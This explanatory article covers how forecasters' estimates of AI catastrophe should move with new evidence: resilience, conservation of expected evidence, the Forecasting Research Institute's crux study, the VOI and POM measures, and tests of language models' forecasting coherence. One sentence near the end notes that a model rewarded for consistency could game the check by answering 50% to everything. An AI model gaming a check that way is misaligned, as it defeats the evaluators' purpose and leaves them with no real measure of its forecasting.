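# Asking forecasters how far new evidence would move their estimates of AI catastrophe

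## Why ask how far a risk estimate would move?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often state the risk as a probability, such as the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Some researchers also ask them how far that probability would rise or fall if a particular event happened in the next few years. The long-run question being forecast is the ultimate question. The expected update is the average size of the change a forecaster anticipates, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

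Suppose two people both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%. One has spent years studying the arguments on each side and follows the experiments on current systems. The other heard the question a minute ago and guessed. If an AI system did something alarming next month, most observers would expect the guess to jump and the studied estimate to shift a little, if at all. The two estimates rest on different amounts of evidence, but a survey that asked only for the probability would record the same answer for both.

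Both figures are subjective probabilities. Each measures one person's confidence in a statement, so people with different information can reasonably give different figures. A conditional probability is a person's confidence in one statement, supposing another is true. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). In research on AI risk, a crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's estimate on the ultimate question. A conditional forecast is that person's estimate on the ultimate question, supposing the crux turns out a certain way.

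How far a crux should move a forecaster's estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An event with a ratio of 1 should not change the estimate, however dramatic it is. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% thinks a serious AI accident before 2030 has a 30% chance of happening if the world is heading for catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it is not. The ratio is 3. Bayes's rule multiplies the forecaster's odds by that ratio, so an accident turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. The chances of no accident are 70% and 90%, so if 2030 arrives without one, the ratio is 70/90 and the estimate falls to about 8%.

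Anyone, expert or novice, who starts at 10% and accepts a ratio of 3 ends at 25%. If the two people in the example both follow the rule but move by different amounts, they must attach different ratios to the same event. One possible reason is that they already hold different evidence.

### The weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) distinguished two things that the 10% combines. The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, while what Keynes called its "weight" depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but on this account it always adds weight. One of Keynes's examples uses two urns, the first with equal numbers of black and white balls and the second with an unknown proportion. A person drawing one ball from either urn should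 give white a probability of one half, but the argument for one half has more weight for the first urn. Keynes also remarked that the more people know about a phenomenon, the less each further observation will usually change their opinion. This connects weight to resilience, the degree to which a probability stays the same under further relevant evidence because much evidence already supports it.

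Keynes was not sure the idea had much use. He thought it plausible that people should consider weight as well as probability when choosing what to do, but he could think of no clear example, and he found no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act. Later philosophers have disputed the claim that relevant evidence always adds weight. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes an urn of 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones, so the probability of drawing blue is 10%. An onlooker then learns that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue is somewhere between 20% and 100%. This information is relevant, but it leaves the onlooker with a vaguer picture than before. Study usually makes an estimate firmer, but the same could happen to a student of AI risk who discovers that a trusted argument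 rests on a confusion.

In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper used the gap between probability and evidence to argue against subjective probability itself. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, reproduces the argument, which Popper called the paradox of ideal evidence. A person who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of one half. The person then sees a report of a million tosses, split almost evenly, and still gives heads one half. Popper argued that if probability measures rational belief, the million tosses have made no difference to what it is rational to believe.

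The statistician Jimmie Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox. The two states of mind give the same probability of heads on one toss, but different probabilities of two heads in a row. After the million tosses, the probability of two heads is one quarter. For the untried penny it is higher, because a first head would be some evidence that the penny favors heads. If the person starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, as Stigler considers, the probability of two heads is one third. The probability of a second head after a first is then two thirds, while someone who has seen the million tosses still gives one half. The difference in evidence doesn't show in the plain probability of heads, but it does show in a conditional probability, which is what a forecaster gives when asked "what would you think if this happened?"

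The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, developed this stability into a property one can measure. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, in *Divergent Level-Relative Chances and the General Principle*, sets out the definition. One lists the further facts that might come to light, F1 to Fn, works out the probability given each of them, and finds the largest departure from the present value:

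resilience of P(A) = 1 − max |P(A | Fi) − P(A)|

A score of 1 means that nothing on the list would move the probability. Skyrms meant the measure for physical chances, such as the chance that a die lands on two, but it also applies to a person's estimate.

Whether an estimate is resilient then depends on which facts are on the list. A one-in-six chance of rolling a two is resilient over facts about the die's color or yesterday's throws, but not over the exact position and spin of the die as it leaves the hand. Skyrms thought that philosophers had "no business" fixing the proper scope of the list in advance. Calling an estimate resilient is therefore incomplete without naming the class of evidence. The expert's 10% might hold through a year of new papers and still fall sharply after one experiment whose result the expert has been waiting for. A novice who could not interpret that experiment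 might not change their estimate at all.

### Two estimates of 10%

Repeatable events, such as launches of a new type of rocket, allow an exact comparison. Statisticians often describe a person's opinion about an unknown frequency with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which behaves as though the person had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new launch adds one to *a* if it fails or to *b* if it succeeds. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(100, 900) both average 10%. The first can stand for the guesser and the second for the specialist.

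| What happens next | Guesser, Beta(1, 9) | Specialist, Beta(100, 900) |
|---|---|---|
| No launch yet | 10% | 10% |
| One success | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| One failure | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| 100 failures in a row | 91.8% | 18.2% |

Skyrms's measure gives the guesser a resilience of about 0.918 and the specialist 0.999 over the class "one more launch". The specialist's score drops to about 0.918 over the class "a hundred more launches". The specialist began with a hundred times as much evidence, so it takes a hundred failures to move the specialist's estimate as far as one failure moves the guesser's.

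The gap comes from the likelihood ratio. For anyone with a Beta(a, b) opinion, a failure today is (a + 1)/a times as probable if the next launch will fail as if it will succeed. This ratio is 2 for the guesser and 1.01 for the specialist. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by each ratio and converting to probabilities gives the 18.2% and 10.1% in the table.

Nobody can draw up such a table for an AI catastrophe, because there are no earlier cases to count, and if one caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it. A commenter on *Credal resilience*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site), points out that coins and dice make resilience easy to explain, but the idea matters most for one-off events. The evidence on AI risk consists of analogies, chains of argument and laboratory results. Each forecaster weighs these privately, so an outsider can't compute how resilient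 the resulting estimate is, but can name an event and ask what probability the forecaster would give if it happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and studies how people judge long-run risks, has asked forecasters how far new evidence would move their estimates of AI risk. Its 2023 adversarial collaboration brought together skeptics, who put the risk at about 0.1%, and concerned experts, who put it at about 25%. Forecasters can be wrong about how much their own estimates would change, and a small expected update may come from entrenchment, a failure to revise by as much as the evidence warrants, as easily as from resilience.

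### Reporting resilience or reporting ignorance

People who distrust their own number usually blur it. They say "roughly 10%", or "somewhere between 5% and 20%", or "unlikely". Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that this throws information away. Listeners cannot tell whether "roughly" covers one percentage point or ten, and an analyst who rounds a 12% risk of famine down to 10% carries an error of one sixth into every later calculation. Lewis would have people give their exact best guess and then add how far they expect it to move. A forecaster might put the risk of famine in South Sudan at 12% and expect to shift by six points after another five hours of work. Or the forecaster might give 12% along with a range, 0% to 45%, for what a panel of superforecasters would conclude. (Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually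 accurate short-range forecasts.)

One objection is that the last digit of an amateur's estimate is noise, and research on forecasting accuracy gives this some support. Rounding to the nearest tenth measurably worsened superforecasters' scores but did no detectable harm to anyone else's. Lewis thinks the harm was there but too small to detect, since coarser rounding, into seven bins, worsened everybody's scores. That is reasonable, but by Lewis's own account even seven bins worsened a typical forecaster's score by only about one percent, so accuracy alone gives most people little reason to bother with the extra precision. A better reason is that it can help with decisions. If a choice depends on whether the risk is 10% or 12%, and the forecaster expects five hours of work to move the estimate by six points, the work is probably worth doing. *Credal resilience* makes the general point that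 new information is usually worth more where resilience is low. The forecaster can also test this expectation by doing the five hours of work and checking how far the estimate moves.

Lewis's examples mostly concern a forecaster's own further thought, while questions about cruxes concern events in the world. Someone who has already spent a thousand hours thinking about AI risk may expect five more hours to leave their estimate unchanged, but expect the next three years of news to move it a lot.

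Other writers doubt that a single probability, with or without a note on its resilience, is the right starting point. One alternative is to use an interval instead. Peden defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure weight as one minus the interval's width, so that an estimate of exactly 0.5 has a weight of 1 and an interval from 0 to 1 has a weight of 0. Peden uses this measure to answer Popper's paradox, because the evidence from the tosses can narrow the interval even while its center stays at one half.

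In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) applies a related method to AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse.) In Lohn's example, an observer has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six faces certainly has a star, which gives a "Belief" of 1/6, and as many as four could have one, which gives a "Plausibility" of 4/6. The difference between the two represents ignorance. Lohn argues that for AI catastrophe, which has no history of repeated events, ignorance far outweighs randomness. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

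The answers are three numbers that add up to one, representing certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The concerned experts' 25% could therefore stand for (0.25, 0.75, 0), a well-informed judgment that catastrophe is the less likely outcome, or for (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), an admission of knowing almost nothing. Arithmetically, the skeptics and the concerned could even have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in their certainty of no catastrophe and their ignorance.

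These triplets capture something like resilience. Suppose a new, independent source assigns 0.1 to certainty of catastrophe and the rest to ignorance. Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining evidence, moves the well-informed estimate from 25% to 27% and the ignorant one from 25% to 97%. The direction is right, but few people would accept near-certainty of catastrophe on the basis of one weak source, and the size of the jump suggests that converting a triplet back into a probability is risky when ignorance is high. Combining experts' opinions is also sensitive to how much of each opinion is ignorance. Two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe have a joint Belief of 0.32 if the rest of each opinion is ignorance, but about 0.04 if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn concedes that the available rules sometimes produce strange results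 and that analysts have had far more practice with probabilities.

Intervals and triplets record how much a forecaster doesn't know, but not which event would supply the missing knowledge or what the forecaster would then estimate. A conditional forecast records both, and once the event has happened, anyone can compare the estimate the forecaster predicted with the new one. However, it covers only events that somebody thought to ask about, whereas Lohn's third number also accounts for what nobody has thought of yet.

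## What rules must a coherent set of expected updates obey?

A forecaster's present estimate limits what the same forecaster can expect to think later. Write U for the ultimate question, an AI catastrophe by 2100, and C for a crux. A catastrophe would come either in a world where the crux had happened or in one where it had not, so

P(U) = P(U and C) + P(U and not C)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(U and C) equals P(C) × P(U | C). The other term splits in the same way, which gives the law of total probability:

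P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

A forecaster who follows Bayes's rule will, after learning the crux's answer, adopt their conditional forecast for that answer. Under a rule called conservation of expected evidence, today's estimate must therefore equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each answer.

Any three of these probabilities normally determine the fourth. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe (U) a 20% chance, the crux (C) a 35% chance, and catastrophe a 28% chance if the crux happens. Cases where both happen contribute 0.35 × 28, or 9.8, of the 20 percentage points. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% of cases where the crux doesn't happen, so P(U | not C) is 10.2/65, or 15.7%.

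This forecaster's estimate has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3 points. The expected rise and fall cancel, because 0.35 × 8 and 0.65 × 4.3 are both about 2.8. The expected update, which ignores direction, is their sum, 5.6 points. A coherent forecaster can therefore expect their estimate to move a good deal, and can know which direction is more likely, as long as the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, equals their present one.

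### Trusting a later self

The rule is much older than research on AI risk. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives its other names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle, which he called Reflection. Suppose a person learned only that they would give some statement a probability of r next year. Under Reflection, they should give it a probability of r now:

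P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

Averaging over every value that r might take gives conservation of expected evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, coined that name in a 2007 essay. One of his examples was the witch trials, where accusers treated both a woman's fear and her calm as proof of guilt. If fear makes guilt more likely, calm must make it less likely. Similarly, a forecaster who would raise their estimate of catastrophe if a dangerous AI capability appeared before 2030 must lower it somewhat if none appears.

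Reflection fails when a person has reason to distrust their later self, such as expected memory loss. A forecaster who has just read a worrying test result may put the chance of AI catastrophe at 30%, but expect to forget the result within ten years and return to 20%. They shouldn't drop to 20% today. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) handles such cases by treating the later self as an advisor. A person who completely trusts an advisor's judgment should adopt, roughly, the opinion they expect the advisor would have if given the person's extra evidence.

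Another reason is that people can expect their future estimates to be irrational. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they board, but they have no reason to raise it beforehand.

The rule also assumes that the forecaster has listed the possible evidence in advance. But they may later encounter an argument or a type of accident they had never considered, and their earlier probabilities could not have averaged over it. The figures they give today must still obey the law of total probability. Their estimate in 2030, however, will reflect both the crux's answer and everything else they have learned by then, including kinds of evidence they had not anticipated.

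### How far a low estimate can expect to climb

Conservation also caps the chance that an estimate will ever reach a given level. Suppose a forecaster is now at *p* and picks a higher level, *x*. They decide to stop following the question on the first day their estimate reaches *x*, or when the answer is known if it never does. The rule holds for each day's change, so the average estimate at the stopping point is still *p*. If the estimate reached *x*, it stands at *x* or more, and otherwise it stands at zero or more. This means that *p* is at least *x* times the chance of reaching *x*, or

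P(ever reaching x) ≤ p/x

A person whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. A 10% chance is coherent only if the estimate ends at zero in the other 90% of cases.

The cap on the chance of reaching the other group's estimate is much lower for skeptics than for concerned experts. A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 0.4% chance to ever reaching the concerned experts' 25%. The cap on falls comes from applying the same formula to the probability of no catastrophe. A concerned expert puts that probability at 75%, and it would have to rise to 99.9% to match the skeptics, so the cap is about 75%. A concerned expert could therefore coherently expect to end up agreeing with the skeptics.

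The uncertainty in an estimate *p* can be measured as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the expected sum of squared changes in the estimate equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test of rational updating on this rule. To prove it for a single change, let *q* be the later estimate. Since *q* averages *p*, the average of (*q* − *p*)² is the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average fall in uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *q*(1 − *q*), simplifies to the same expression.

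The forecaster at 20% starts with an uncertainty of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). The expected squared change from learning the crux's answer is 0.35 × 0.08² + 0.65 × 0.043², or about 0.0034, so the crux should remove about 2% of the uncertainty. For someone at 10%, the uncertainty is 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9), which is also the expected total of all squared changes until it is known whether the catastrophe happens. A ten-point swing adds 0.01, so nine such swings reach the expected total. One forecaster might exceed it because the news was unusually dramatic. If many forecasters exceed it on many questions, they are probably reacting to noise, and if they fall well short, they are probably revising too little.

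### What the 2023 study could check

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) used conservation to ask fewer questions. They asked participants for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the probability of each crux, and the probability of catastrophe if the crux happened. From these three answers, they calculated the probability of catastrophe if the crux didn't happen. They used that figure to work out the crux's value of information, their measure of how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether the crux happens.

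Some answers implied an impossible fourth figure, the probability of catastrophe if the crux did not happen. For example, a participant might put catastrophe at 20%, the crux at 35%, and catastrophe if the crux happened at 60%. The probability of both would then be 21%, more than the 20% given to catastrophe overall, so the fourth figure would have to be negative. The researchers asked participants who gave impossible answers to revise them. They dropped six sets of forecasts because the participant declined or the revised answers were still impossible. They dropped another seven because the implied figure was exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible but which they considered too implausible to be anything but a mistake. These thirteen sets were 2% of the 647 collected, and four came from one question, on whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk.

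Rosenberg and colleagues thought a rate of 2% was consistent with competent people making a few honest mistakes, though they acknowledged that some sets might be coherent only by accident. Accidental coherence is common. For any given crux probability and conditional forecast, any estimate of catastrophe within a band of width 1 − P(C) is coherent. If someone picked all three figures uniformly at random, the band would average half the available range, so half of the sets would pass. Real answers aren't random, but the example shows how lenient the test is. A skeptic who gives catastrophe 0.1% and a crux 1% can give any conditional forecast up to 10% and still pass. The 2% also leaves out mistakes that participants corrected when asked.

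A more basic limitation is that the researchers used the conservation rule to calculate the fourth figure, so every set that passed necessarily satisfied the rule. One concerned participant, given the alias Vincent, put a 35% chance on "transformative growth", meaning a year by 2070 in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if that happened, and the calculated figure if it didn't was 13.9%. Together these imply an overall estimate of 30%. If asked for the fourth figure directly, Vincent might have said 20%. The implied overall estimate would then have been 34%, and Vincent would have had to change at least one of the four figures to make them consistent. The check cannot detect this kind of inconsistency because detecting it requires asking for both conditional forecasts separately.

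One skeptic, Participant 21, found an inconsistency without the check. The participant's initial estimate was 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. On a call, the participant asked how likely events in the next seven years were to change that figure, and answered that the chance was about 50% and any change would "almost certainly" be upward. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The participant raised the estimate tenfold and later raised it again to 0.0001%, explaining that the last change had "very little in the way of logic".

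The first change did have logic behind it. If an estimate has a 50% chance of rising and otherwise stays where it is, its expected future value is higher than its present one, which violates conservation. The right size for the correction depends on how far the estimate would rise, which the participant did not say. A tenfold correction is right if the expected events would multiply the original estimate by 19, because the average of 1 and 19 is 10. The participant could also have restored coherence by keeping the original number and accepting that seven quiet years should lower it. With a 50% chance of rising, the estimate could then have doubled at most.

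### Predictable worry

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many people make this mistake without noticing. The essay appeared soon after the release of GPT-4, when Carlsmith saw previously unworried people become much more worried about AI. Their change of mind would be reasonable if the model's abilities had surprised them, but hard to justify if they had expected AI to improve about this fast and became worried only because they could now see it.

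Carlsmith gives an example about GPT-6, which was then far in the future. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart" and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But GPT-6 feels remote, so they guess that a scary-smart version would raise their estimate only to 20%, and they report 18% today. When the model arrives and is as smart as they expected, they jump to 50%.

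Such a person can lose money predictably. Suppose they agree in advance that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. At 20% the ticket seems to be worth $20, so this looks like a good deal. Once GPT-6 arrives they value the ticket at $50, and by their own new estimate they are losing $20. (Collecting on the ticket would of course be difficult.)

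Carlsmith found the same error in his own work. In 2021 he put the risk of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. These estimates implied a risk of about 8% if such systems were built, but he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he faced one. Soon afterward he more than doubled his estimate. By the *p*/*x* bound, he should have thought an increase that large was less than 50% likely.

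Someone with an extreme estimate must think it unlikely that they will later move far from it. The philosopher David Thorstad once estimated the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a 0.01% chance that it will ever rise above 0.2%. Carlsmith applies the same rule to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

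There are several objections to the argument, most of which Carlsmith raises himself. One is that some people can reasonably expect to become more worried for a while. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. They will pass a sign after one mile only if there is no waterfall. They think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so they now put their risk of death at 8%. They are 80% sure that they will pass no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. A skeptic about AI risk who thinks advanced AI is likely, but probably safe, is in a similar position. But this justifies only a limited increase, and the missing sign would not justify a jump to 50%.

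Fear felt when danger is close may also be a worse guide than calm judgment from a distance, as it is for someone with a phobia of flying. Carlsmith calls this a judgment call and mostly trusts his future self, who will have much more data. That is a reasonable default for someone who will have watched the systems at work, but less so for someone reacting to a vivid demonstration or their friends' mood. A skeptic who expects to be swayed by others can coherently predict that their estimate will rise and refuse to raise it now.

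Human estimates may also not be precise enough for these rules. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50 and then, a second later, one in 10^40. By the bound, the speaker should have given that change a chance of at most one in ten billion. Carlsmith thinks it would be silly to conclude anything about the speaker's rationality, because the speaker never had worked-out expectations about their own later answers. The same problem could affect Participant 21, whose estimate was also tiny and who admitted to arguing with themselves over the number of zeros.

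Carlsmith also reports that his own worry varies from day to day. Grace suggests that this happens because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days. If so, a large swing might not mean the person has learned anything, and an average over many days would measure their opinion better than any single answer.

The rules can do harm if people use them to defend an old estimate. Someone who once estimated 0.00002% and now finds 20% plausible might keep their estimate low because they had considered such a change almost impossible. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the better estimate. Conservation of expected evidence constrains what a person expects at one moment, and gives them no reason to keep an estimate they now think was a mistake.

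When thousands of people become more worried after the same product launch, they are all responding to one event, so an outside observer can learn little from their agreement about whether they tend to update predictably. The observer would need to know what each of them had expected beforehand, or to follow them through many events.

### The same test on language models

Language models are better subjects for this test than people because a researcher can ask a model for all four figures in separate conversations, so its earlier answers can't influence the later ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models this way on ten logical rules, including conservation of expected evidence. The paper counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving a 50% chance that something will happen and a 60% chance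 that it won't. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the conservation check on 47% of the sets built from forecasting-site questions and 45% of those built from news articles.

Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. Forecasters that violated a simpler rule, that P(A) × P(B | A) should equal P(A and B), tended to have worse scores, with correlations of about 0.9 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.7 on the news questions. For conservation, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.8 on the forecasting-site questions, depending on how the researchers measured violations, and close to zero on the news questions. Adjusting the answers of a small model, GPT-4o mini, to fit particular rules made them more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate.

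He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting opinion predicts how that opinion will change as it reasons. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.) A second model rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief, and used its slope as the score. Conservation implies a slope of zero. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start low, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

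The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 setups where a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested questions of value. At 0.037, a belief that started 50 points higher tended to gain about 2 points more with each step. On forecasting questions, larger violations went with worse Brier scores. The models reasoned without new evidence, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to an event. It also depends on the model that rated the beliefs. If that model rated a conclusion as a stronger belief only because its wording was firmer, the slope would be positive even if the belief hadn't changed, though human raters mostly agreed with the ratings.

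More recent models do better, at least on small problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and asked for each term in the law of total probability separately. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from those implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. When the problem stated every probability, all the models were nearly exact on simple calculations, but some were inconsistent on problems with several linked claims. The gaps were widest when a model had to both interpret words like "usually" and combine linked claims, which is closer to what a forecast of AI risk requires. Within each model, less consistent answers tended to be less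 accurate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62.

Longer reasoning did not make Potash's models more consistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally break Bayes's rule but improve greatly when they can reason and run code. The two results are compatible because all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent, while Filbry and colleagues also tested models that did not reason at all.

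*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still describes incoherence as the normal result of asking a model to forecast real events separately. Training can reduce this incoherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites one team that rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. Rewarding consistency directly is riskier, since a model can pass the conservation check by answering 50% to every question.

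## How is the informativeness of future evidence measured?

A set of forecasts can be coherent even if the evidence it describes would not change the forecaster's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data from the 2023 study, includes a skeptic with the alias Eve who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gives a 15% chance to a crux about AI-driven cyberattacks but would still say 3% if the attacks happened, so learning whether they happen would not change Eve's estimate. Other cruxes differ in how much they would move an estimate and how likely they are to do so. Ranking them requires a single number that combines the two.

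Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure value of information, or VOI. In decision theory, the term usually means the benefit that information brings to a choice, but this measure doesn't involve a choice. It is based on the log score, which grades a forecast by taking the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the published figures, a forecaster who gave 100% to an event that happened gets a perfect score of 0, one who gave 10% scores −1, and one who gave 1% scores −2.

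Suppose a forecaster is now at *p* and some answer would move them to *q*. Once they hold the new estimate, they will expect it to score better than the old one by

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The first term covers the case where the catastrophe happens, which the forecaster now thinks has probability *q*. The logarithm of *q*/*p* is the improvement in score in that case. The second term covers the case where it doesn't happen. If the estimate moves, one of the terms is negative, since a higher estimate, for example, scores worse if there is no catastrophe. The sum is never below zero. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use it to compare probability distributions of all kinds.

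VOI averages the divergence over the crux's two answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

The earlier example of a forecaster at 20%, who gives the crux 35% and would move to 28% if it happens and 15.7% if it doesn't, is Rosenberg and colleagues' own. Its VOI works out as follows:

- If the crux happens: 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.04092 − 0.03295 = 0.00797
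- If it doesn't: 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) = −0.01653 + 0.01920 = 0.00267
- VOI: 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

The result is sensitive to the inferred 15.7%. If the forecaster had been asked directly and said 18%, the same formula would give 0.0032, nearly a third less. The Forecasting Research Institute's software package for these calculations, *voivod*, has a separate function for people who supply all four probabilities.

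### Setting a maximum

A VOI of 0.0045 means little without something to compare it with. The natural comparison is the most informative answer possible, which would be the answer to the ultimate question itself. Someone at 20% would then move to 100% or to 0%, and the VOI formula reduces to

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

This quantity is the entropy of the ultimate question, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is also the forecaster's expected log score with the sign reversed. *Scoring alternative forecast distributions* traces this equivalence to work on scoring rules by Savage in 1971 and by Matheson and Winkler in 1976. For a forecast of 20%, the entropy is 0.217. Dividing VOI by entropy gives the percent of maximum (POM), here 0.0045/0.217, or about 2.1%. POM is the same for any logarithm base because the base cancels out in the division.

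In information theory, VOI is called the mutual information of the crux and the ultimate question. The ratio P(U | C)/P(U) in the formula equals P(U and C)/(P(U) × P(C)), and the ratios for the other three combinations of outcomes can be rewritten the same way. VOI is therefore the average, over all four combinations, of the logarithm of the ratio between each combination's probability and the probability it would have if the two questions were unrelated. For unrelated questions, every ratio is 1 and the average is zero, as with Eve and the cyberattacks. The expression is also symmetrical, so by this forecaster's probabilities, the crux carries as much information about the catastrophe as the catastrophe would carry about the crux.

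Mutual information equals the expected fall in entropy, so POM is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that they expect a crux to remove. The divergence equals the fall in entropy only when both are averaged over the two answers, although *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related study that used interviews to find cruxes, describes them as equal for a "yes" alone. Learning something important can leave a forecaster less sure than before. In the example, a "yes" moves the estimate from 20% to 28%, which is closer to 50%, so entropy rises from 0.217 to 0.258. A "no" lowers it to 0.189, and the weighted average of the two changes is a fall of 0.0045.

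### Small estimates and large ratios

Simpler measures exist, and the choice among them matters most for forecasters whose estimates are near zero. The table compares the forecaster whose estimate is 20% with one who starts at 0.1%, gives a crux a 1% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 1% if it did.

| Measure | Estimate 20%, crux 35%, then 28% | Estimate 0.1%, crux 1%, then 1% |
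|---|---|---|
| Estimate if the crux doesn't happen | 15.7% | 0.091% |
| Expected update | 5.6 points | 0.018 points |
| Ratio of new estimate to old after a "yes" | 1.4 | 10 |
| Expected squared change, as a share of *p*(1 − *p*) | 2.2% | 0.08% |
| VOI | 0.0045 | 0.00006 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.217 | 0.0034 |
| POM | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The expected update from the crux is about three hundred times larger for the forecaster at 20% than for the one at 0.1%, but the two cruxes are almost equal on POM. The squared measure is close to POM for the forecaster at 20% but more than twenty times lower for the one at 0.1%. The difference comes from how the scoring rules treat a confident forecast that turns out wrong. If the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 1% beats one who said 0.1% by a full point on the base-10 log score, but their squared errors are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998.

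Rosenberg and colleagues chose the log scale because many of their participants were making changes near zero. The researchers thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. VOI still ranks the larger move higher, with a divergence of about 0.0015, nearly nine times the 0.00017 for the smaller move. The log scale does narrow the gap, since the larger move is thirty times the smaller in percentage points. Only dividing VOI by its maximum, which gives POM, reverses the order, with 4.9% for the move from 0.1% and 0.8% for the move from 15%. POM therefore fits the researchers' intuition better as a way to rank cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues prefer POM for a similar reason, because raw VOI penalizes people who start with a low estimate.

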